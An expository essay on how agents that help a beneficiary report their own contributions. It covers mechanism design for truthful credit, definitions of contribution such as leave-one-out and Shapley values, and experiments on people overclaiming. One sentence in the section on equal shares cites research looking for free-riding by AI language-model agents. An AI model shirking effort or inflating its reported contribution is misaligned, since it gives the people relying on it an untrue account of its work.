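# Self-reported contributions and truthful credit claims among agents that help

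## The setting: helpers, a beneficiary and a reward that depends on reports

A credit claim is a statement of how much an agent contributed to a good result. People make such claims in job reviews and in the author notes of scientific papers. Software agents can make them when several work on one task and each earns a reward for its part. A claimant whose reward rises with its claim has a reason to exaggerate. Finding reward rules that remove this reason is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to choose rules for agents with private information and their own interests.

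The *helpers* are the agents whose actions may have improved someone's situation, and the *beneficiary* is the person or agent who ends up better off. A *designer* sets a rule in advance for dividing a reward among the helpers, and pays the reward. The designer may be the beneficiary, an employer or a platform. A helper's *contribution* is the part of the beneficiary's gain due to that helper, and a helper's *credit* is the share of the reward that the rule assigns to that helper.

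Ideally, each helper's credit would equal its contribution and the designer would pay accordingly, but the designer usually can't observe individual contributions. It can measure how much better off the beneficiary is, but not which helper caused which part of the improvement. This is still the standard assumption in contract theory. In *Fair Team Contracts* (2025), for example, a principal (the party that hires and pays) observes whether a joint project succeeds but not what each team member did. The designer therefore asks the helpers, since each knows what it did and those who worked side by side have often seen one another's work.

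When a designer asks people for information, their answers can depend on how they expect it to be used. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, describes his first job at a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, where he collected data for a planning model that would advise top management on investment. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to enter so that the model would give their own plans enough money. Data came in slowly, and factories with shared operations disagreed about them. After some months, Holmström proposed dropping the project, partly because honest figures were hard to obtain and partly because he suspected gaming.

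### Three helpers and a gain of 12

Suppose helpers A, B and C raise a beneficiary's gain by 12 units, of which A contributed 6, B contributed 4 and C contributed 2. The designer has 12 units of reward to hand out. The contributions add up, so there is no dispute over how much of the gain is "due to A", as there could be if one helper's work were useless without another's.

The obvious rule is to ask each helper for its own contribution and to pay in proportion. If the claims are $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, then B's credit is

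$$12 \times \frac{r_B}{r_A + r_B + r_C}.$$

With honest claims everybody gets exactly what it contributed. Now let B alone exaggerate:

| B's claim | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 392 | 0.18 | 11.76 | 0.06 |

B's credit keeps rising with its claim and approaches 12 without reaching it, so B has no best claim. The same is true of A and C, because a larger claim always brings a larger credit as long as somebody else claims something. Greed isn't needed to start the escalation. Once B has claimed 12, A has to claim 14 just to get back the 6 it earned, and that claim reduces what B and C receive.

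A designer might cap the claims at 12, on the ground that nobody can have contributed more than the whole gain. Then every helper claims 12, whatever it did, and each receives 4. The reports no longer carry any information, and the rule has become an equal split with some lying on top. (*Overclaiming* is the general name for reporting a larger contribution of one's own than the true one, whether on purpose or by honest error.)

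### What to ask of a rule

A *mechanism* is a fixed rule that turns the agents' reports into credit or payments. The formula above is one, and so is giving each agent 4 regardless of what anyone reports.

*Budget balance* means that the credits add up to exactly the reward available. Proportional credit meets this condition because 3.6, 7.2 and 1.2 add up to 12. The credits in each of the table's other rows also add up to 12. A rule can balance the budget and still give credit to the wrong helpers, because the condition concerns only the sum.

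A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if no agent can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Proportional credit fails this test because B can raise its reward from 4 to 7.2 by lying. The equal split passes, but only because reports don't affect rewards. A and C each get 4, though A contributed 6 and C contributed 2.

A weaker requirement is that a mechanism be *truthful in equilibrium*, meaning that honesty is an agent's best choice if the others are honest. Proportional credit fails this too, because B gained by lying while A and C told the truth. Suppose instead that all three helpers saw everything and that the designer asks each of them for the full division. If at least two answers agree, the designer pays according to that answer, and if all three differ, it pays nobody. This rule is truthful in equilibrium. When A and C honestly answer "6, 4, 2", for example,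 B gets 4 whatever it says, so it gains nothing by lying. But the rule is not dominant-strategy truthful. If A answers "10, 1, 1" and C answers "1, 1, 10", an honest B gets nothing, and it would do better to copy A and collect 1. The rule also breaks budget balance whenever all three answers differ. A more worrying weakness is that a shared false answer is as stable as the true one. If all three answer "4, 4, 4", none of them can gain by changing its answer alone.

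Truthful reporting can still be an equilibrium in less artificial settings. In *How to share it out*, Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2014) studied a team in which only the leader knows how productive the joint work will be. If shares are fixed, the leader may announce high productivity to make the others work hard while slacking off, and teammates who foresee this ignore the announcement. They solve this by making the shares depend on the announcement, the output and a noisy ranking of who worked hardest. The shares always add up to the whole output, and an honest announcement followed by efficient effort is an equilibrium.

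### Equal shares and Holmström's theorem

Splitting the reward equally would remove the reason to lie in self-reports, but it would also weaken the incentive to help. Helpers choose how much to do, and they give something up when they help.

In the example, suppose a contribution of $e$ units costs A $e^2/12$, B $e^2/8$ and C $e^2/4$. The efficient efforts, which maximize the gain minus all costs, are then 6, 4 and 2, where each helper's last bit of work costs exactly what it adds. The gain is 12 and the costs are 3, 2 and 1, which leaves a surplus of 6. Under an equal split, though, A bears the whole cost of an extra unit but keeps only a third of what it adds. A therefore stops at 2, B at 1⅓ and C at ⅔. The gain falls from 12 to 4 and the surplus from 6 to 3⅓. This is *free-riding*, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) looks for it in AI agents as well. Unequal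 fixed shares don't prevent it, since in this example a helper with share $s$ does only $s$ times the efficient amount, and the shares add up to 1. If credit is proportional to claims and claims are capped, every helper claims the maximum and gets a third, so the designer gets false claims as well as free-riding.

Let $x(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the output of $n > 1$ agents with hidden efforts $a_i$, and let $v_i(a_i)$ be agent $i$'s cost of effort. A sharing rule pays agent $i$ the amount $s_i(x)$, with $\sum_i s_i(x) = x$ for every $x$, and may include bonuses and fines that depend on the total. Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that, under ordinary smoothness assumptions and if efficiency requires every agent to work, no such rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no agent gains by departing alone.

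With a smooth sharing rule, efficiency requires that an agent's marginal product equal its marginal cost, $\partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'$, and equilibrium requires $s_i'(x)\,\partial x/\partial a_i = v_i'$. Both can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so that each agent receives the whole of the last unit. The shares of that unit would then add up to $n$, but budget balance requires them to add up to 1. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a "fake proof" because the designer may choose a rule with jumps, and gives an argument that covers those rules too. In the example, suppose the total is 11.9 instead of 12. Any of the three agents could have slacked by 0.1, saving almost 0.1 in effort. To deter all three, the designer must cut each agent's pay by about 0.1, or about 0.3 altogether. But budget balance requires the designer to pay out all 11.9, so total pay can fall by only 0.1.

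The theorem is about effort that varies by degrees, because its proof relies on the same shortfall being possible from any helper. If each helper could instead only help fully or not at all, at the same costs of 3, 2 and 1, the total would identify a single helper who held back. A total of 10 means that C did, 8 means that B did and 6 means that A did. The designer can then withhold that helper's credit and reward the other two in full. This balances the budget, and everybody helping is an equilibrium.

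The result also depends on its other assumptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it can fail when agents are risk-averse. If output is low, a lottery picks one agent to pay a fine to the others, and the fear of being picked keeps everyone working, provided the fines can be large enough or the agents are risk-averse enough. Battaglini, in *Joint Production in Teams*, showed that the result can also fail when output is measured in more than one dimension. With three helpers who each choose one kind of effort, two separately measured dimensions are in general enough to reconcile efficient effort with a balanced budget.

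Holmström's own solution was to give up budget balance. In the example, the designer could promise A 4, B 3 and C 2 if the gain reaches 12, and nothing otherwise. Each helper nets 1 after costs and loses its whole payment by slacking. Border points out that, oddly, the team always produces more than its members receive under such schemes, here by 3. Someone outside the team has to keep the remainder, and Rasmusen noted that this outsider then profits when the team falls short. The scheme also permits a bad equilibrium in which nobody helps because nobody expects the others to.

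### Why individual credit is attractive, and what it needs

All of these difficulties disappear if the designer can pay each helper its true contribution. Each helper would then keep all of every unit it adds, so A would stop at 6, B at 4 and C at 2. With additive contributions, the payments would add up to exactly the total of 12. The theorem does not rule this out, because it restricts only rules that base payments on the total alone.

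Much cruder information will do. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2009), in *Efficient Tournaments within Teams*, assumed only a noisy ranking of who worked harder. In their main example two partners produce $\alpha(e_1 + e_2)$ at a cost of $e_i^2/2$ each, so that efficient effort is $\alpha$. The partner ranked first gets a share $s$ of the output and the other gets $1 - s$. A number $r$ measures how sharply the ranking responds to effort. In equilibrium each partner's effort is

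$$\frac{\alpha(1 - r + 2rs)}{2}.$$

An equal split, $s = 1/2$, yields half the efficient effort. Setting the expression equal to $\alpha$ gives $s = (1+r)/2r$. The winner takes everything when $r = 1$ and three quarters when $r = 2$, and the shares are nearly equal when the ranking is very precise. Below $r = 1$ the loser would have to pay in, which many real partnerships rule out. The budget balances in every case.

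Information about individual contributions seems to raise average contributions only when it affects pay. In a team experiment, *Feedback in voluntary contribution mechanisms* (2001), some participants learned what each teammate had contributed and others learned only the total. Average contributions were the same, though they varied more between groups under individual feedback. Pay can also bring out the right effort without tracking contribution. *Fair Team Contracts* includes a case in which two agents have the same effort cost and the one who contributes more receives less. A designer who wants correct credit for its own sake, and not just to encourage effort, therefore needs more than the tournament provides.

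Individual credit also raises the stakes of every report. Holmström now advises against strong financial incentives inside firms in most cases, citing the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. The lecture also gives a test, called the informativeness principle, for which information is worth basing pay on. An additional signal improves a contract if and only if it reveals something about what the agent did that the existing signals do not. B's claim about itself fails this test when B would claim 12 no matter how much work it did.

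That leaves the designer with three resources, the first of which is the reports of others. A and C may have seen what B did. In *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, Miller (1997) proved that when output depends on effort without any randomness, a partnership can sustain efficient effort with a balanced budget if a single partner observes at least one other and reports on what they did. But witnesses who want the same reward may gain by withholding credit from B. In *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, a survey of contests in which competitors judge one another, Olckers and Walsh (2024) describe a tie between two candidates for a prize, one of whom can win outright by not nominating the other, even if the other deserves the nomination.

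The designer can also compare reports. If the gain was 12 and the claims are 6, 12 and 2, they add up to 20, so somebody has overclaimed, although the sum does not reveal who. Finally, the designer can check the facts, by inspecting records of the work or by finding out what the beneficiary would have gained without B. Olckers and Walsh distinguish three approaches that correspond closely to these resources: rules under which a participant's report cannot affect its own chances, rewards for truthful reports, and audits. Most of the theory concerns the first. A designer can combine the approaches. Checks cost money, but claims that exceed the gain by 8 are a good reason to pay for one.

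## What makes a credit claim true

In the three-helper example, a total above 12 revealed an overclaim only because each helper added the same amount whether or not the others took part. In joint work, though, one helper's part is often useless without another's, or several helpers do the same job at once. How much of the result is "due to A" then has more than one defensible answer, so a credit claim can be true or false only under a stated definition of contribution.

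### Three definitions

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ helpers, and let $v(S)$ be the gain the beneficiary would have if only the helpers in group $S$ took part, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The *leave-one-out contribution* of helper $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is what the beneficiary would lose if $i$ dropped out and everyone else stayed.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, starts from a different thought. Let the helpers join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in the gain at the moment it joins. The rise usually depends on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

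$$\frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $B_\pi$ is the group of helpers who join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Only this formula meets all four of these requirements: the credits add up to the whole gain, a helper who never adds anything gets nothing, helpers who play the same role get the same credit, and the credits for two separate gains add up to the credits for the two combined. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) rely on these requirements in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* to divide credit among language-model agents.

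*Credit by convention* assigns credit according to some visible fact about the work, without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, last-click credit in advertising follows the rule that the last to act gets the credit.

When three helpers make additive contributions of 6, 4 and 2, leave-one-out and Shapley both give credits of 6, 4 and 2. They differ once the helpers' contributions depend on one another.

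### Two keys, or three copies

Suppose A and B each hold one of the two keys to a safe containing 12 units. Neither key opens it alone, so $v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = 0$ and $v(\{A,B\}) = 12$. Without A the beneficiary gets nothing, so A's leave-one-out contribution is 12. B's is also 12, and the two add up to 24. The Shapley value averages what each helper adds over the two orders in which they can join. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12, so each helper's Shapley value is 6.

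Now suppose that A, B and C each send the beneficiary a copy of the same missing document at the same moment. The document is worth 12, and one copy is enough. Without A, the beneficiary still gains 12, so A's leave-one-out contribution is 0, and so are B's and C's. Their contributions add up to 0, even though the beneficiary gained 12 and only these three helped. In the Shapley calculation, only the first helper to join adds anything. Each helper comes first in two of the six orders and so gets $12 \times 2/6 = 4$.

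A mixed case is useful too. Let A hold one key to the safe while B and C hold duplicates of the other.

| Case | Leave-one-out | Total | Shapley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive contributions | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 |
| Two keys, both needed | 12, 12 | 24 | 6, 6 | 12 |
| Three copies, any one enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |
| One key, plus either of two duplicates | 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 8, 2, 2 | 12 |

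When helpers join the group one at a time, the successive rises must add up to 12. The leave-one-out method treats every helper as if it had joined last. If helpers add more when more of the others are present, as with the keys, joining last is the most favorable position and the total is 12 or above. If they add less, as with the copies, the total is 12 or below.

Honest claims can therefore add up to more or less than the whole. A total above 100% proves that some claim is false if contributions are additive or the designer asked for Shapley values, but not otherwise. A total of exactly 100% does not prove honesty. In the last row, claims of 12, 0 and 0 add up to the whole, but all three are false as statements of Shapley value. Under leave-one-out, any single claim above 12 is false, provided the other helpers would not have left the beneficiary worse off than no help at all.

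A convention avoids this arithmetic, and a log can often show who acted last, which helps when claimants have something to gain from the answer. But a convention gives no answer when three copies arrive together, and it can reward work that made no difference. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives a small example. A router (a program that chooses among agents' answers) uses agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. By convention, the agent whose answer the router used gets the reward. If both answers are correct, agent 1 gets 0.8 on average, yet its leave-one-out contribution is 0, because agent 2 alone would have earned the same total. If only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 gets 0, although its presence lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.2, a contribution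 of −0.8. In both cases, agent 1 gets its contribution plus the expected reward it took away from agent 2.

### Parfit against shares

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to divide a joint benefit into shares when deciding what to do. The first mistake in his chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is the "share-of-the-total view", on which five people who together save a hundred lives have each saved twenty.

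Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform are enough to raise the lift and save them. Four others are ready to go, and I could either join them as a fifth or save ten people elsewhere by myself. On the share-of-the-total view I should join, because my share would be a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty, which is more than ten. But then the ten people elsewhere die needlessly. Parfit tries to repair the view by subtracting whatever my joining takes from the others' shares. Each of the four drops from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20, so my corrected share is zero and the view correctly implies that I should save the ten.

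In a second mission, a hundred people can be saved only if all four possible rescuers take part, and I could instead save fifty people elsewhere. My share of the hundred is 25, so even under the repaired view I should go elsewhere, and fifty more people die than had to. A second repair adds what I contribute to the others' shares, which is 75, and brings my total to 100. Each of the four then counts as saving all hundred, which abandons the idea of shares. Parfit's simpler statement is that an act benefits people by as much as they are better off because of it. When the comparison is with my not taking part, this benefit is my leave-one-out contribution. Parfit answers the complaint that the four totals add up to 400 lives by saying that each rescuer does save a hundred, though with the others' help.

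The argument also counts against using the Shapley value to guide effort. In both missions the rescuers are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal shares, 20 in the first and 25 in the second. Rewarding rescuers by Shapley value would tempt the fifth rescuer onto the crowded platform and draw the fourth away from the mission that needed everyone. Rewarding them by leave-one-out value would encourage the right decision in both cases.

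A defence of the Shapley value is that it answers a different question from Parfit's. Parfit asked where a rescuer should go, whereas the Shapley value divides a fixed total. In the two-key example, a designer has 12 units to hand out, but giving each agent its leave-one-out contribution would require 24. Holmström's theorem involves a similar conflict between efficient effort and a balanced budget. It is hard to see how any single definition could give both the right guidance and shares that add up.

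The zeros in the case of the three copies are more troubling. Parfit has a parallel case in which five people stand on a platform when four would have been enough. No individual made a difference, but together they saved everyone. His answer in 1984 was that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. He defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members, by all acting differently, would have prevented the benefit. This excludes bystanders. For the three copies, the group is A, B and C, and its contribution is 12. On the platform, though, if any two of the five had left, the lift would have stopped, so ten groups tie for smallest and there is no way to choose among them. Parfit acknowledged this difficulty and left it for a later section.

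Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He compares the agents in such cases to people standing in a flat valley, where no one person's step leads to higher ground. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's charge that the appeal to groups gives weight to mere participation, which is what Parfit had rejected in the share-of-the-total view, but the article defends a reading of Parfit that avoids this problem. A designer doesn't have to settle the moral question, but should notice that "the three of us produced 12" can be true while each of the three truthfully reports a leave-one-out contribution of 0.

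### Pre-emption and actual cause

Suppose next that A repairs the beneficiary's heating at nine o'clock. B was already on the way and would have made the same repair at ten. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, meaning that one cause takes effect first and prevents a second from doing so.

A's leave-one-out contribution is 0, because B would have done the job if A had stayed at home. The Shapley value gives each of them 6, even though B repaired nothing, because $v$ measures what each group could have achieved, not who did the work. Most people would say that A did it. Parfit was willing to depart from ordinary speech here. On his account, if I save someone's life when another person would certainly have saved it anyway, I haven't benefited the person I saved, and I should have gone to save someone else's arm that nobody else could save. This seems right as advice to A beforehand but wrong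 as a description of who repaired the heating, and a credit claim usually describes the past.

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to define that descriptive notion, which they call *actual cause*. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, represent a situation by variables and by equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Under their definition, one still asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause, but one may ask this under changed circumstances, so long as the change doesn't interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. In one of their examples, two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and each is a cause of the fire whether both matches were needed or either was enough. By the same reasoning, every helper is a cause in the examples of the two keys and the three copies.

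Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the test. An event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Some other variables exist such that, if they keep the values they actually had and the event is changed, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

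In the heating case, one of the variables records whether B's repair took effect, which it did not. If we hold that fixed and imagine that A stayed at home, the heating remains broken, so A is a cause. If we imagine that B stayed at home, nothing changes, whatever we hold fixed, so B is not a cause. In the case of the three copies, two would remain without A's, so the cause is all three acts together and each is only "part of a cause". This is close to Parfit's smallest group, but the third condition permits several minimal causes at once. On the crowded platform, every pair of rescuers is a cause, and each of the five rescuers is part of one.

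A verdict of "cause" is still only yes or no, and a reward needs amounts. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* based on the original version of the definition. Let $k$ be the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on helper $i$ alone. The degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

if $i$ is a cause, and 0 otherwise. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five others must switch before one voter becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win each of the six has degree 1. Applied to the examples here, each key holder has degree 1 and each sender of a copy has degree 1/3. Multiplied by 12, that matches leave-one-out for the keys and Shapley for the copies.

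People seem to judge responsibility in roughly this way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The Chockler–Halpern model predicted participants' judgments of individual responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number. However, the model's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, which is a defect if they are used to divide a reward. They add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 one.

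Another objection is that the answer depends on how someone builds the model. Chockler and Halpern work through a pre-emption case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the model omits whose rock hit, the two throwers are symmetrical and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model includes that detail, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if one refuses to consider the odd circumstance in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a virtue because it moves the argument to which model describes the situation better. That reply is fair in philosophy or in court, but it is less reassuring when the people supplying the model want the reward. B, who repaired nothing, gains from a model that leaves out whose repair took effect.

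Researchers have not agreed on a definition of actual causation either. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and arrives at twelve distinct formal definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that a definition is useful.

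### Why one number per helper is not enough

Ben-Gal and Tong proved that when helpers interact, no definition of credit can give each helper a single number so that the members' numbers add up to $v(S)$ for every group $S$. Such numbers exist only if no helper's effect ever depends on who else is present.

The proof starts with groups of one helper, which require $i$'s number to be $v(\{i\})$. The value of every larger group must then be the sum of what its members would achieve alone, which is true only in the additive case. In the two-key example, each helper alone achieves 0, so both numbers must be 0, but they must also add up to 12.

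The remedy is to let a contribution depend on its background. Write $\Delta_{i|S}$ for what $i$ contributes when the members of $S$ are already there, and require that, whatever the order in which a group assembles, its members' contributions add up to the group's value. Only one definition meets this requirement:

$$\Delta_{i|S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

To see why, take any order for $S$ and put $i$ at the end. The contributions then add up to $v(S \cup \{i\})$. Without $i$ they add up to $v(S)$. Every other term is the same in both sums, so the difference is $i$'s contribution. With three helpers, each has four possible backgrounds, which makes twelve numbers instead of three. A's copy of the document contributes 12 if nobody else has sent one and 0 against the other three backgrounds.

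Ben-Gal and Tong point out that this doesn't refute the Shapley value, which is an average of these background-dependent contributions and still divides the gain of the full group exactly. But it can't predict the value of every smaller group. A's Shapley value is 4, while the beneficiary would lose 0 without A, and A would have achieved 12 alone. Computing the Shapley value also requires knowing $v$ for every group, including groups that never worked together, and with 20 helpers there are more than a million groups.

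Jiang and colleagues raise a further objection, which also applies to leave-one-out. In a chain of language-model agents, the effect of a group can depend on the order in which its members act and on how later agents use their output, so $v(S)$ may not be well defined until someone specifies the workflow. Rerunning the work without one agent can also change what all the later agents write. They propose tracing which pieces of content supported the final answer in the one run that took place, then using a Shapley-style method to divide credit among those pieces. Their method relies on a language model to judge what supported what, and they don't claim there is one correct map of the supports.

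### What a report form has to specify

A designer can call a credit claim false only if the form used to collect it specifies the baseline, who else is present, and what counts as gain.

"Without A" can mean several things, so the form needs a *baseline*. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish *removal*, which deletes an agent and runs the rest, from *retention*, which keeps the agent but replaces what it did this time with its average performance. If A adds 6 every time, it contributes 6 under removal and 0 under retention. Removal seems the natural choice for a reward, but it has no meaning for a process that can't run without one of its stages. The form must also specify whether the others would have reacted to A's absence. In the heating repair, A contributed 12 if we hold B's inaction fixed and 0 if B would have come at ten. What is normal in the situation may help decide this, and Halpern (2014),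 in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that normality is well known to influence people's judgments of cause. A designer might reasonably count on B if B was the engineer on duty, but not if B was a neighbor who happened to be free.

*Who else is present* determines the background $S$. "With all the others taking part" gives leave-one-out contributions, "by yourself" gives $v(\{i\})$, and "on average over all orders of joining" gives the Shapley value. If sequence matters, the form has to specify that too.

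A's contribution depends on *what counts as gain*. Suppose the beneficiary loses 1 unit for each hour without heating. If gain on the form means only that the heating worked by the end of the day, A made no difference. If it means comfort over the whole day, A contributed 1 unit, because A repaired the heating an hour earlier than B would have.

A helper can honestly give an untrue answer even to a precise form. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but from what each one knows, his expected responsibility is 1/10. Chockler and Halpern call this expected responsibility *blame*. Ten helpers who each submit a repair to a program, when only one repair works, are in the same position. The form should therefore say whether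 it wants the helper's best estimate or a statement of fact, because 1/10 is correct only as an estimate.

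## How credit reports go wrong: overclaiming, concealment and honest error

A helper can give a false answer even on a precise form. False answers differ in who could contradict them, as the table shows for helper B. The true contributions are again 6 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C.

| Misreport | Example | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating one's own work | B: "I contributed 8" | A and C, if they saw the work |
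| Inventing work | B: "I also tested everything last night" | Perhaps nobody, unless there is a log |
| Omitting or denying another's work | B: "C took no part" | C |
| Downgrading a rival's quality | B: "C's part was careless" | C, or anyone able to judge the work |
| Shifting the time of an act | B: "I fixed the heating before A arrived" | A, the beneficiary or a timestamp |
| Vouching for a friend | B: "A contributed 9" | C, who loses by it |
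| Trading favorable reports | A and B each praise the other | C, but A and B outnumber C |

Denying C's work and running down its quality are both *concealment*, which means leaving out, denying or understating what another agent contributed. Among competitors, it can help as much as boasting does. Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024) point out in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* that when the highest total score wins, giving oneself three extra points has the same effect as taking three points off every rival. Competitors can therefore still gain from concealment when a designer ignores what they say about themselves.

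### Work that nobody saw and work that somebody hides

Suppose B claims to have spent an evening testing the result, but didn't. If the designer asks A and C, they can honestly say they saw nothing, but they would say the same if B had tested alone, so their answer doesn't count against B. Only something that the testing would have changed can expose the lie, such as a log or the size of the gain. If B claims 3 units for the testing, the claims add up to 15 but the gain is only 12, so somebody has overclaimed. But if the beneficiary also had some luck worth 3 units, the gain would be 15 and the claims would match it, with B taking credit for the luck.

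Denying C's work is riskier, because C knows what it did and wants the credit. The denial succeeds only if the designer doesn't ask C (for example, because B reports for the whole team), C doesn't realize that its work mattered, or C has accepted something in return for keeping quiet. Asking C doesn't settle who is right, since C could be inventing work, but the designer now has two conflicting statements and knows what to investigate. A and C couldn't provide such a lead about the imaginary testing. It therefore makes sense to question everyone who might have helped, not just those who claim credit.

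### Overclaiming without lying

Many false claims are sincere. In *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked both spouses in 37 married couples to estimate separately their own share of the responsibility for 20 household activities. The two spouses' shares added up to 103% on average, according to Schroeder (2017) in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*. The excess is small, but the spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which people wouldn't do if they were only trying to look good. Ross and Sicoly proposed that people judge their share by the examples that come to mind, and their own acts come to mind more easily. Herschlag (2020), in *The individual and the team in collaborative science*, writes that he is fully aware of the time he spends cleaning up after a roommate, but much less aware of the time the roommate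 spends cleaning up after him.

If people overlook what others do, they should overclaim more in larger groups, where there is more to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, tested this in four studies. In each, some participants estimated only their own share, while others first had to think about the rest of the group. The table shows the total claimed by group members in three of the studies, as Schroeder reports it.

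| Who made the claims | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of journal articles, own share only | 205% (3 authors) | 261% (6 authors) |
| Other authors of journal articles, taking co-authors into account | 194% (3 authors) | 220% (6 authors) |
| Teams in a handgrip contest | 104% (3 members) | 114% (6 members) |
| People remembering a group they had worked in | 141% | 171% |

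The figures for authors come from a survey that Caruso and colleagues published in 2006, in which the totals averaged 140%. The later analysis accounted for author order and filled in estimates of the first authors' claims, and its totals were much higher. The trend with group size is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the totals. The totals are also doubtful for the 1,962 people who recalled a past group, because each total had to be extrapolated from one member's claim.

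The remaining study involved 699 MBA students in a negotiation course, who had nothing to gain by overclaiming, as Medical Xpress (2016) noted. In study groups of eight or more, members' claims added up to over 140%. But the students and the authors were already in large or small groups, and large groups might have differed in ways other than size. Schroeder and her coauthors avoided this problem in the handgrip contest by randomly assigning 339 museum visitors to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as possible in a minute. Visitors in teams of six who rated only themselves claimed 122.8% in total. Each claimed 20.5% on average, when the true average was 16.7%, so an error of about four points per person was enough to produce an excess of nearly 23 points.

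Honest claims can total more than 100% when helpers depend on one another, but the contest also rules out this innocent explanation because squeezes add up. Scientific papers are less clear-cut. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) treats inflated claims as a bias, but some of the excess may come from disagreement over what counts. The mathematician Tanya Khovanova asked friends who had written papers together, separately, how much each had contributed. Her *Authors' Contributions Conjecture* describes two who each claimed 80%, one for having the breakthrough idea and the other for doing "all the work". Both remembered what the other had done but weighed it differently.

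### Telling lies from honest error

An inflated claim looks the same whether the claimant is lying or mistaken. Kinnl, Möller and Walter (2023), in *Borrowed Plumes*, separated the two by changing what a claim was worth. They recruited 2,747 people online and put them in anonymous pairs. The partners took turns moving tiles in a sliding puzzle, and each then claimed a share of the solution. A good move reduces the number of moves still needed, and a bad move increases it. A's true contribution, in percent, was

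$$100 \times \frac{\text{A's good moves} - \text{A's bad moves}}{\text{the pair's good moves} - \text{the pair's bad moves}}.$$

If A makes five good moves and one bad one while B makes three good and one bad, A has contributed four of the six net good moves, or 67%. Participants knew the formula, but they could hardly apply it while racing to finish.

| What the bonus rewarded | Average claim |
|---|---|
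| Accuracy | 55.5% |
| A high claim, at no cost to the partner | 67.2% |
| A high claim, taken from the partner's bonus | 58.4% |

Participants with a reason to be accurate still overestimated their contribution by 6.1 points on average, through honest error. Among people who had contributed equally, a reward for exaggerating added another 11.4 points, but only 2.7 when it came at the partner's expense. This last case most resembles helpers dividing a fixed reward among themselves, and in it honest error was more than twice as large as deliberate exaggeration.

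The largest possible bonus for a claim was only 50 pence, and people may lie more for a promotion. Some people lied far more than others. When exaggerating cost the partner nothing, 27% of men and 20% of women claimed the full 100% in the first round. Across the experiment, 71% of those who ever claimed 100% did so every time. Men and women were equally overconfident when accuracy paid, but men claimed about 3 points more than women when exaggeration paid.

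The more serious finding for a designer is that even honest claims revealed little about who had contributed more. Even with a reward for accuracy, a participant who had contributed 10 points more than another claimed only 1.3 points more. Kinnl and her coauthors chose a puzzle in which contributions are hard to track, so this is probably close to the worst case. Still, removing every reason to lie in this experiment would have left reports that barely distinguished the helpers.

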